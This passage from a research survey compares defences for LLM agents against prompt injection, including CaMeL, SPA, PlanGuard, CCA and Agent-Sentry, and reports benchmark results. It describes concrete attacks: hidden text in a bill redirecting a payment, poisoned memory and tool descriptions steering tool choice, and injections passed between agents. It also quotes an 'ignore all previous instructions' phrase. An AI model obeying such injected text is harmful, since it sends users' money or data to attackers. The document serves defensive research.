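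On GPT-4o and Llama, checks by the same model caught at most 25% of the attacks. Comparing the plan with one from a different model caught 71% to 89% on GPT-4o and all of them on Llama. However, the comparison also flagged every DeepSeek-R1 plan for two types of attack, although Wang measured no change in those plans. It probably flags any large difference between two planners, and planners that are not under attack differ too. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner avoids the problem without a detector.

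### Stored memory

An agent with long-term memory gives its planner a third input, *m*, which is whatever earlier sessions stored, so the plan becomes *π* = *P*(*q*, *D*, *m*). The planner may then follow an instruction that an attacker got into memory in an earlier session, even if it has read nothing untrusted in the current one.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, built a test framework called MEMFLOW to measure this. They tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 36 tools from each of two agent toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. Each tool had a safe and a risky version, and the agent's instructions favoured the safe one. The researchers stored a malicious preference through ordinary conversation, cleared the session and then gave the agent a harmless task.

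The agent chose the risky tool in 97% to 100% of trials. Stored text meant to change the order of steps, such as putting a transfer before its audit, succeeded in 53% to 69% of trials. Both rates were zero with clean or harmless memory. The default prompt told the agent to put stored preferences above its default guidelines. Removing that sentence lowered the risky-tool rate only to 94% for two of the models and not at all for Gemini. Adding 100 harmless records had a similarly small effect.

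Summarising conversations before storing them helped more. The malicious preference then remained in only 61% to 64% of cases, but the attack worked in all of those. Xu and colleagues also tried keeping system rules and user preferences in separate stores, first alone and then with an instruction that system rules take priority. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent still chose the risky tool.

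| Toolkit and model | One store | Two stores | Two stores and priority instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, GPT-5 mini | 100% | 88.9% | 8.3% |
| LangChain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 2.8% |
| LangChain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 63.9% |
| LlamaIndex, GPT-5 mini | 97.2% | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| LlamaIndex, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 94.4% | 58.3% |
| LlamaIndex, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% |

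With the same instruction, Claude's rate was 2.8% in one toolkit and 58.3% in the other, so a developer would need to test the exact combination in use before relying on the instruction.

Dongol models a reported attack in which a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory and later conversations loaded it. The fence fails if the system trusts memory. It works if the system counts loading memory as an untrusted read, but the agent then loses the fenced tools at the start of every session. A planner can avoid that by not reading memory, but it would then have to ask the user to repeat anything they had told it before.

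### Tool descriptions

The remaining input is *D*. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting them to outside services. As *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) explains, a server advertises each tool with a name, a description in ordinary language and an input format, and the model treats the description as trusted. According to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), a poisoned description gets in because the agent's software requests the list of tools at start-up and stores the descriptions without validating them. A supplier can also change a tool later without notifying the user (*Spoofing the Toolbox*, 2026), so reviewing a tool once is not enough.

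An attacker's tool can alter the plan without appearing in it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes an attack in which the description of a harmless-looking backup tool leads the planner to add a step that sends an email. The email tool is genuine, and the planner never selects the backup tool. A validator would approve the email because the plan includes it.

Measured success rates vary widely, partly because the attacks have different aims. *Spoofing the Toolbox* reports an average of 83% for descriptions optimised to make agents choose a malicious tool. In one condition of *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), success rates for three models averaged 36% and ranged from 0% to 72%. *MCP-ITP* (2026) raised the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, from 48% to 84%, while detectors in some settings found as few as 0.3% of the malicious tools. AgentDojo puts its injections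 in the data that tools return, so a good score there is no evidence about this weakness. *VIGIL* (2026) rebuilt AgentDojo's environment with 959 cases of tampered definitions and deceptive tool feedback to fill the gap.

Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) found in *ACE* that two earlier defences which separate planning from execution both trusted tool descriptions. They used a malicious description to manipulate the planner of one of these defences, IsolateGPT. Their own system removes *D* from the first stage of planning, in which a model writes an abstract plan from the user's request alone. For the bill, this plan might be "read the document, find the payee and amount, make the payment". A second stage matches each step to an installed tool, and software checks the result against rules about which data may reach which tool. The plan runs only after this check, with the tools isolated from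 each other.

A poisoned description can no longer add an email to the plan, because the system writes the list of steps before reading the description. It might still get a malicious tool chosen for one of the steps, such as making the payment. The rules on data limit what such a tool receives, but a payment tool has to receive the account number and the amount. ACE blocked every attack in InjecAgent, a set of injection tests, as well as the new attacks that Li and colleagues devised.

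## Running only what the plan contains

A plan written from trusted input is useful only if software makes the agent follow it. In IsolateGPT, the earlier defence that Li and colleagues attacked through a tool description, the planner writes a detailed sequence of steps, but the system keeps only the list of tools mentioned in it. Another language model then picks each step from that list after reading whatever the previous tool returned, so a malicious tool can steer the rest of the task through its output. Strict designs remove that choice by blocking any call outside the plan once the plan exists.

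### A fixed list of actions

The simplest strict design is the plan-then-execute pattern that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. The agent reads the request and commits to a fixed list of tool calls. It then makes those calls and may read what they return, but the results cannot change which calls come next.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still alter a call's arguments, as in attack B, and that harmless-looking commands can do damage in combination. In one of their examples, an assistant that organises files commits to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. An injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The pattern also does not protect against an injection that the user pastes into the request.

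"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it proposes agents that can do less. Some of its patterns put much tighter limits on what untrusted text can influence. Suppose a user wants this month's invoices sent to the accounting department. In the map-reduce pattern, the system gives each file to a separate model without tools, which may answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can use a malicious file to get a wrong "yes", but could have achieved the same with a forged invoice.

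The most general pattern replaces the list with a program, and CaMeL is the system that researchers have studied most closely.

### How CaMeL runs a plan

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, is a 2025 system from Google DeepMind. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a user who wants to tell Bob about a meeting. Bob's address is somewhere in a team channel. Slightly simplified, the plan is:

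```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = ask_quarantined("find Bob's address", messages, EmailAddress)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the request and the tool descriptions and writes this program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the messages in the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls itself.
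3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools, and its answer must fit the format that the program requested, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and attaches a record, called a capability, of where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call.

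Separating the two models stops an attacker from adding a call. An injection posted in the channel can at most corrupt the quarantined model's answer, so that "address" contains the attacker's address. Capabilities are meant for this case. The interpreter records that the address came from the channel, and a policy can forbid messages to recipients from such a source. But the same policy also blocks the user's legitimate request, because Bob's real address comes from the same channel.

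How much CaMeL protects therefore depends on the policies written for it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) separate the two kinds of protection. An agent has control-flow integrity if it follows only a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. A system is "CaMeL-secure" under a set of policies *S* if it also enforces *S* on every tool call. When *S* is empty, the two properties are the same. The paper's experiments used no policies, so the results measure only the protection that comes from the program's structure.

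The interpreter also has flaws. *The LLMbda Calculus*, a formal study of information flow in agents, identified a type of dependence that CaMeL's tracking can miss. Consider this fragment:

```
approved = False
if bill_mentions_discount:
    approved = True
```

If the bill mentions no discount, the assignment inside the branch never runs. The interpreter may still treat "approved" as trusted, even though the bill determined its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also points out that CaMeL's procedure for retrying a failed program lies outside the interpreter. Each new attempt starts with no record of untrusted influence, although it depends on error messages from the previous attempt.

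Information can also leak without appearing in any argument. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a loop that fetches a web page n times, where n is a secret number. Anyone who can read the site's access log can learn the number by counting the visits.

### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies a policy only when execution reaches the call in question, so a plan may do half its work before the interpreter stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check between writing the plan and running it. Their software turns the program into a finite-state machine, with states for points in the program and transitions for the possible steps between them. It marks the states with the tools called so far and the origin of each argument. A model checker, which is software that examines every path through such a machine, then tests rules such as

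AG(call_send_money → ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", and a value is tainted if it comes from an untrusted source. The plan for the December bill breaks this rule because both the payee and the amount come from the file. The check would reject the plan before anything opened the file.

Some rules apply to a whole run and do not fit policies that check one call at a time. For example, a security team might require that any incident ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. When a plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns the path that breaks it, and the software describes the problem to the planner, which tries again. This feedback is fairly safe because no tool has returned any data yet. The check assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

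ACE, the system by Li and colleagues that plans without reading tool descriptions, also checks a complete plan in advance. The attacker in their model can do more than plant text, and may control a tool's description, input format and code. Suppose a user asks the agent to email a file to a colleague. ACE's abstract plan connects an invented file reader to an invented email sender, and its concrete plan replaces these with an installed disk app and an installed email app. Software then traces each piece of data through the concrete plan and checks it against the user's rules, which arrange apps and data in a lattice, an ordering of security levels. ACE rejects any choice of apps that would send private data to an app without the necessary clearance. In the third stage, isolated execution, a rule-based program runs the checked plan, and barriers between the apps stop one from reading another's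 data or using its abilities.

Li and colleagues report that ACE stopped all attacks in Agent Security Bench, another set of injection tests, and completed more than 80% of the tasks in a tool-use benchmark from LangChain.

### Agents that call other agents

Strict execution protects an agent whose instructions come from a trusted user. In larger systems, the "user" may be another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the protection can then fail, even if every agent runs CaMeL.

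Their system had a coordinating agent, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent notifications. The user asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had placed an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, because neither planner saw the database's contents. But the coordinator put the summary into its instruction to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request. The planner wrote a two-step plan to message Julie and email the attacker.

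Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data. To prevent it, they give each call between agents two channels, one for an instruction to the receiving planner and one for data that the planner cannot read. The interpreter enforces the separation by refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

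They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attack cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with the two channels. Boundary laundering accounted for every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents. The benchmark is a weak test for some newer models, such as GPT-5.5, which had an attack success rate of zero even with no defence.

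### Requests that build on earlier ones

A planner that ignores memory avoids the injections stored there, but it cannot build on earlier requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves an invoice from the company Acme on Monday. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

SPA lets Tuesday's planner use the invoice without reading it by storing each result with a security label and a description of what it is. The planner wrote that description on Monday, before any tool ran, so it contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday the planner sees only the descriptions, finds the relevant one, and writes a plan with a step that retrieves the result. The interpreter fetches the result and its original label when it runs that step.

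Plans in SPA can use only six kinds of step. They can retrieve a stored result, call a tool, question a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch, or loop. They cannot do arithmetic or assemble text from templates, which makes it easy for software to trace every dependence before the plan runs. Each value *v* has a confidentiality level *C*(*v*) and an integrity level *I*(*v*), meaning how secret and how trustworthy it is. A value derived from several sources is at least as secret as the most secret of them and no more trustworthy than the least trustworthy. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

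*C*(*s*) ≤ *C*(*d*) and *I*(*d*) ≤ *I*(*s*)

The first condition keeps secrets away from tools that lack clearance for them. The second keeps untrusted data out of tools that require trusted input. If the invoice determines whether a branch runs, SPA treats every step in that branch as influenced by the invoice, a dependence that CaMeL's interpreter can miss.

When a plan fails the check, SPA ends the request without telling the planner why, because Girrens and Wang want to prevent the planner from adjusting an unsafe plan until it passes. Nikolaou and colleagues do send the planner an explanation.

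SPA was tested with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, on AgentDojo and on a version of it that splits each of the 97 user tasks into two to five successive requests.

| Benchmark | Flow check | Utility without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| AgentDojo | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

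On the original benchmark, planning first left only four successful attacks out of 949, all of them in banking. The flow check prevented those four but reduced utility by 24 percentage points. It rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the plan passed an untrusted tool's output to a tool that required trusted input, as a plan to pay a bill from a file does.

Hiding the stored values reduced utility only slightly by comparison. When an earlier request had stored a suitable result, the planner retrieved it 95.4% of the time with the flow check off. In a control experiment that let the planner read stored values, utility rose from 62.5% to 65.9%, while the attack success rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. The small rise in attack success does not show that reading stored values is safe, because the benchmark's attack was not designed to stay inactive until a later request.

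SPA also has an optional mode that copies ACE's abstract tools. Its utility on AgentDojo was only 14.1%, even without the flow check. In about three-quarters of these runs, the software could not match an invented tool to an installed one. A stronger model might match them better.

### What strict execution costs

In *DRIFT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared CaMeL with their own, more flexible defence on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 30.7% of cases, and the agent completed 48.3% of user tasks under attack. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed 35.4% of user tasks under attack. CaMeL also used about seven times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

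GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model, and CaMeL depends heavily on the planner's ability to write a correct program. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models with AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that a coordinator shares among four specialist agents. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For those two, separating instructions and data added less than one point to the loss. Better models therefore seem to reduce the loss considerably, but have not eliminated it.

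One drawback is that CaMeL's planner has to write the code that reads a tool's output before seeing that output. An ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its structure, but for CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. They also found that in AssetOpsBench, a specialist agent with no data for the requested machine or dates sometimes returned data for a different machine or period. The coordinator's program continued with the wrong data because it had no step to check for this.

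Enforcing policies can also greatly reduce utility. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's utility fell by about half, to 37.5%, when its policies were on. With the policies off, some injections succeeded. The paper's system, Randori, had about the same utility with policies on as CaMeL had with them off, and it resisted the attack in all but 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. If that result holds on other tasks, much of the loss comes from how CaMeL tracks data and how its rules are written, and a better design could avoid it.

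### Tasks that a plan cannot foresee

AgentDojo favours strict designs because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn*. In each of *AgentDyn*'s 60 tasks, the agent must adapt to something it finds and needs at least one helpful instruction from a third party to succeed. These tasks are also longer and use more software.

| Average per user task | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
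|---|---|---|
| Tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |
| Steps | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Applications involved | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The simulated environment responds to the agent as a real one would. If the agent fills in a form to request an invoice, an email with the invoice attached arrives in the inbox. The injections appear only in places an outsider could plausibly control, such as a banner ad on a web page.

One obstacle is a bank that requires verification for payments above $500. When the agent tries to pay, the bank replies that it has emailed a one-time password. The agent then has to find the password in the inbox and submit it, which the user never mentioned. A plan with only the payment step cannot continue. CaMeL's program could include a branch for this reply, but only if the planner knew the bank might send it. Other tasks involve a missing download folder, or a code upload that conflicts with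 someone else's changes. A good planner with good documentation could prepare for any one of these, but it would need a branch for each possible surprise.

Some requests cannot be planned in advance, however many branches the plan has. In one scenario, the user says that John has sent an email about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow his instructions. The steps exist only in the email. A system that takes its steps from the email loses the guarantee that strict execution is meant to provide, because an attacker who could alter the email could also choose the steps. The user may be happy to give John that authority, but a plan fixed in advance cannot express it.

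The table shows utility on AgentDyn without an attack for four of the twelve models. The tool filter, the simpler defence, chooses a set of tools at the start and disables the rest.

| Model | No defence | Tool filter | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. Its attack success rate was also zero, but that is little evidence of security when the agent accomplishes nothing. The tool filter's results support *AgentDyn*'s explanation. The filter usually removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but became essential later, such as the one for reading the inbox.

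CaMeL may also have scored zero with every model partly because nobody had adapted it to the new environment. It needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, which is why Ma and colleagues left it out of their own tests on AgentDyn. They classed 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. CaMeL's failure on these 18 does not contradict the earlier explanation, because even a fully specified task can run into an unexpected password check.

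It is also unclear how often real requests need a plan that changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data determine which actions it takes and in what order, and expect a sufficiently flexible plan to serve most requests. However, AgentDyn includes emails that require this. About 6% of AgentDojo's tasks need a changing plan, and all of AgentDyn's do by design, but neither figure comes from a sample of real requests.

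### Fewer questions for the user

Comparing a strict design with an undefended agent leaves out the time a person spends approving consequential actions when the operator does not trust the agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that deterministic defences both guarantee security and reduce this reliance on human oversight. Software can allow any call that the policies show to be safe, so the user has to approve only the others. In the example of the message to Bob, the user would confirm one address and the rest of the plan would run unattended.

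A planner that knows the policies while it writes the plan can choose steps that need fewer approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes such a planner, PRUDENTIA, which worked more independently and completed more tasks than earlier deterministic defences under the same policies. AgentDyn cannot measure this advantage because its agents are instructed to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation. Its designers added that instruction because agents kept stopping to ask.

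*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) also favours defences built into the system, but argues that human oversight is unavoidable because some cases will always be ambiguous. The first bill from a new supplier is one such case. The paper identifies the main challenge as reducing the burden on the user without losing security or utility.

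## Comparing each action with the plan

A strict design stops when a task needs a step that the planner did not foresee. Other designs let the agent read results and choose its next call, and have a validator compare each proposed call with the plan. The plan doesn't have to work as a program, since nothing executes it. However, the planner and the agent write their calls independently and may describe the same harmless action differently, so the validator has to distinguish such differences from an attack.

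### PlanGuard's algorithm

In PlanGuard, Gong and Deng's system, the planner writes a reference set of actions, each consisting of a tool name and its arguments. When the agent proposes a call, the validator applies three rules:

1. If the tool and all its arguments are identical to an entry in the set, the call passes.
2. If the tool does not appear in the set at all, the validator blocks the call.
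3. If the tool appears but with different arguments, a language model judges the call.

The first two rules only compare strings. Under the third, the judge receives the instruction, the reference set, the proposed call and the reasoning the agent wrote before making the call. It should return true if the difference is harmless, such as "lastweek" for "last_week", and false if the new arguments no longer serve the user's intent.

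For the December bill, the reference set contains a call to read "bill-december-2023.txt" and a payment whose recipient and amount the planner could not fill in. The agent's first call matches exactly and passes. In attack A, the hidden text then makes the agent propose a password change. The set contains no password tool, so the validator blocks the call without consulting the judge, whatever the attacker writes in the file.

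In attack B, the agent proposes a payment to the attacker's account. The payment tool is in the set but the arguments differ, so the call goes to the judge. The genuine payment would go to the judge for the same reason. The judge has not read the bill, so in both cases it sees a request to pay a bill, a planned payment without a recipient, and a proposed payment to some account. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limitation with nearly the same example, a request to pay the bill in an email. For future work, they suggest extracting the payment details with fixed rules.

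The reference set also does not record the order of calls or how many times each should occur. A call that matches exactly passes no matter how often the agent repeats it, and the judge does not receive a list of earlier calls, so a second payment of the same bill would look much like the first.

### The test on InjecAgent

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an existing benchmark that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. Each request needs one tool call that fetches outside content, such as reviews of a dentist. That content includes the attacker's instruction to use a different tool, for example to book an appointment with the dentist. In 510 cases the attacker aims at direct harm, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. In the other 544 the attacker tries to steal data, so the agent must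 first retrieve private information and then send it to the attacker. The benchmark assumes that the agent has already made the user's call correctly and tests what it does next.

Zhan and colleagues found that GPT-4 carried out 24% of the attacks, and 47% when the injected text began with an order to ignore all previous instructions. Gong and Deng used a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, for every role. They also told the agent to execute any command it found in a tool's output, so that the model's own caution would not hide the effect of the defence. Without a defence, 72.8% of attacks succeeded, averaged over the two subsets.

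| | Direct harm | Data stealing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 56.90% | 88.67% |
| Attack success, exact matching only | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, exact matching and judge | 0% | 0% |
| False positives, exact matching only | 27.00% | 38.01% |
| False positives, exact matching and judge | 0.97% | 3.28% |

Exact matching alone reduced attack success to zero, so the judge added nothing to security in this test. Gong and Deng correctly describe the zero as a structural result, because every InjecAgent attack relies on a tool other than the one the user's request needs. A validator that checks only tool names will stop these attacks as long as the planner lists the right tool. The scoring rules even discard runs in which the agent calls the user's tool again, treating them as invalid output. The test therefore consists of 1,054 variations on attack A and no cases of attack B.

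Exact matching rejected 27% to 38% of legitimate cases, even though each request needs only one call and the planner and the agent are the same model. Differences in arguments must have caused nearly all of these false positives, because the judge removed nearly all of them and it can overturn a rejection only when a call has unexpected arguments.

It is unclear how reliable the two final rates are. Both subsets contain the same 17 user requests, so if the legitimate cases came from InjecAgent, they cover few kinds of behaviour. Differences in the requests also can't be the reason one subset's false positive rate was more than three times the other's. The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 1.49%, which is not the average of the two, and the paper does not explain how it was calculated. A longer session would also give the validator more chances to stop the agent wrongly.

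### What the judge reads

Gong and Deng argue that even an attacker who knows how PlanGuard works would struggle to deceive the judge, but they did not test this. Such an attacker would have to make the agent place a persuasive message inside an argument. Tools also reject badly formatted arguments, so a message in a date or currency field would cause an error before the judge saw it. Format checks would not stop a message in a free-text argument, such as the body of an email. Attack B needs only a valid account number, not a message to the judge.

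The agent's reasoning gives the attacker a more direct way to influence the judge. Gong and Deng criticise other defences for asking a possibly compromised model to examine its own intentions, yet their judge reads what that same model wrote just before the call. A hijacked agent could write that the supplier has recently changed banks, and no format check applies to that text. Withholding the reasoning from the judge would prevent this, but the judge would lose a useful clue when an agent openly writes that it is following an instruction in the file.

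Gong and Deng also want the judge to tolerate an agent's honest failures, provided the deviation shows no malicious intent. This helps keep false positives low, but an agent that misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder might also pass.

### The Cognitive Control Architecture

*Cognitive Control Architecture (CCA)* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed plan called an intent graph. Each node is a planned tool call, and each arrow leads to a call that may come next. If a value is not available during planning, the planner writes a placeholder naming the node that must supply it. In the bill example, the recipient's placeholder would point to the output of the call that reads the file.

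Before each call, ordinary code makes two quick checks. The call must be a permitted successor of the last approved one, and each argument must come from either the user's instruction or an approved earlier node. If both conditions hold, the call runs at once. A second payment fails the first check, and a payment to an account number from an unrelated document fails the second. But attack B passes both because the attacker's account number comes from the bill, so CCA would make that payment without consulting a model.

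A call that fails either check goes to an adjudicator, which calculates a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

*S* = 0.1*M* + 0.7*C* + 0.1*P* + 0.1(1 − *R*)

- *M* measures how close the call, together with the agent's justification for it, is in meaning to the user's goal. Software turns both texts into vectors and computes *M* = (cos *θ* + 1)/2, where *θ* is the angle between them.
- *C* is a language model's rating of how necessary the call is for the user's goal.
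- *P* is the trustworthiness of the source that prompted the deviation.
- *R* is a fixed risk for each tool, such as 0.1 for reading a file, 0.9 for deleting one and 1.0 for transferring money.

If *S* is at least 0.5, the adjudicator approves the call and adds it to the graph. Otherwise it blocks the call, and the agent proposes another.

With these weights, *C* almost alone determines whether a call passes. A call that the language model rates 0.72 passes whatever the other three numbers are, and one it rates 0.28 fails even if the other three are perfect. Liang and colleagues want high-risk actions to face stricter scrutiny, but replacing a file read with a money transfer lowers the score by only 0.09, which an increase of 0.13 in *C* cancels out.

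In attack A, the password change is not in the graph, so the adjudicator scores it. Paying a bill does not require a new password, so *C* should be close to zero and the call should fail. However, the model that supplies *C* also reads the output of the previous call, here the file containing the attacker's text, so the attacker could influence *C*. PlanGuard avoids this risk by comparing tool names, which the attacker cannot influence, but it blocks every unlisted tool, whereas CCA can approve a harmless step that the planner left out.

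Liang and colleagues tested CCA on AgentDojo. In the DeepSeek rows below, every figure except utility without an attack is an average over four standard attacks. MELON is an earlier defence that reruns the task to find actions that do not depend on the user's request.

| Agent model | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without attack | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | None | 11.99% | 89.69% | 81.67% |
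| DeepSeek-V3.1 | MELON | 0.16% | 72.16% | 43.76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | CCA | 0.34% | 87.63% | 86.43% |
| Kimi K2 | None | 29.50% | 86.6% | 74.18% |
| Kimi K2 | CCA | 0.53% | 84.54% | 82.51% |

CCA was almost as secure as MELON and reduced utility far less. It also used fewer tokens, an average of about 3,900 compared with 12,800, because the adjudicator runs only after a deviation. With no defence, three of the four attacks succeeded in under 3% of cases, so the DeepSeek average mostly reflects the fourth, whose success rate CCA lowered from 41.31% to 0.84%. None of the four attacks was specific to CCA.

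AgentDojo has a flaw that affects utility under attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that the injected text sometimes overwrites information the user's task depends on, and gives the December bill as an example. An agent that ignores the injection then has no bill to pay, so the case counts against even a perfect defence. The case also differs from attack B, in which the bill remains readable and only the account number changes.

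Liang and colleagues removed each part of the score in turn, using Kimi K2. Without *C*, attack success rose from 0.53% to 4.95% and utility under attack fell from 82.51% to 66.49%. That comparison transferred all of *C*'s weight to *M*, so it shows that text similarity is a poor substitute for the judge, but not how the graph would perform if the validator blocked every deviation. Removing *M* made very little difference.

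The trust value *P* stayed constant in these tests. In the full design, it rises after each deviation the adjudicator judges benign and falls after each one it judges malicious. A source that deceived the adjudicator once would therefore gain trust for its next attempt.

### Learning the baseline from past executions

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, do without a declared plan. Their system learns from an agent's earlier runs, much as Forrest and colleagues learned normal behaviour from system calls, though it also learns from recorded attacks. For every argument, it records whether the value came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. A proposed action then goes through up to three layers:

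1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding calls and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows the call below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes anything in between to the next layer.
2. An allowlist holds the recipients, account numbers and similar values that appeared in earlier legitimate runs. This layer allows a call if its values are on the list and come from trusted sources.
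3. A language model judges whatever remains.

Sequeira and colleagues' examples of banking patterns suggest how this would work on the bill. Reading a file and then changing the password occurs only in attacks, so a system can detect attack A from that pattern without any information about the user's request. Reading a file and then sending money occurs in both attacks and legitimate runs, so the first layer can't determine whether attack B is an attack. Attack B fails the second layer's check because the account number is unfamiliar and comes from an untrusted file.

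A judge then reviews the payment. Unlike PlanGuard's judge, it reads an excerpt from the bill and checks whether the account number appears in the document's ordinary content or in a passage containing commands. It would probably catch a line at the end telling the agent to use another account. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it would not reliably catch a fake invoice with the attacker's account number in the usual place.

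A learned baseline is looser than a plan written for one task. For example, Attack A would look less unusual if many customers had legitimately changed their passwords after the agent read a file. But a baseline shows what the agent actually does after reading a result, which a planner has to guess.

The baseline also depends on how the developers label past runs. Sequeira and colleagues label a run benign if nothing the agent could read contained an injection. If the agent did something harmful on its own in such a run, the system would learn to treat that behavior as normal.

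They replayed recorded runs and counted how many benign runs the system allowed and how many attacks it blocked. They compared two versions of the first layer, one using a machine-learning classifier and the other using combinations of hand-written tests. The table gives the share of benign runs allowed, then the share of attacks blocked.

| Runs used to build the system | Runs used to test it | Learned classifier | Hand-written tests |
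|---|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark | Other runs from the same benchmark | 96.4% / 96.8% | 89.3% / 95.3% |
| Their own benchmark | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4% / 90.9% | 79.1% / 95.0% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Other runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 69.1% / 91.2% | 87.1% / 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | Not tested | 95.1% / 94.3% |

Sequeira and colleagues added some runs from their own benchmark for the learned classifier in the third row, because AgentDojo and AgentDyn supplied only 126 benign runs. The abstract quotes the last row, where the system had already seen every test run. The researchers justify this by noting that the hand-written policies of competing systems also cover the whole benchmark. The second and third rows are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new requests.

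Utility fell in the second row partly because requests in AgentDojo and AgentDyn leave details such as the payee entirely to outside files. Most requests in Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark state at least one sensitive value, such as the account number, which they consider more realistic. If users do give the account number, a validator can compare the payment with it and easily catch attack B. But if users have to copy that number from the bill, they are doing part of the agent's job themselves.

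### How much to leave to a judge

With the learned classifier, Agent-Sentry's judge decided only 3.1% of actions on Sequeira and colleagues' benchmark. They kept the share small because they regard a judge as a brittle defence that attackers can manipulate. Its performance also depended on its prompt. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, nearly as good as the complete system, but these figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5% when the same model had an untuned prompt.

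*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to specify and check agent behaviour, reports on judges that criticise a plan so that the planner can revise it. The judges found up to 90% of the problems and raised no false alarms. The survey also warns that these checks carry no formal guarantee, because a model that writes an unsafe plan can also justify it when asked to review it. This is a particular concern when one model fills every role, as in PlanGuard's test.

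Exact rules avoid that problem, but they need enough information to separate legitimate calls from attacks. Sequeira and colleagues illustrate this with Progent, which they ran with one fixed policy for each agent. In some office tasks the user wants to email a colleague named Lily, while in another an injection makes the agent email her. A rule based only on the address must allow both messages or block both. On their benchmark, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs.

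Rules can instead refer to where a value came from and what happened earlier. In *Soteria* (2026), each tool has a precondition that a call must satisfy, and policies can restrict the order of calls and the origin of their arguments. Before execution, the program verifier Dafny checks that every call in the plan meets its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every possible run obeys the policies. The agent then uses the plan as guidance, and software blocks calls that break the rules. A rule about origins could distinguish the two emails to Lily without a judge.

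## Deciding which departures to allow

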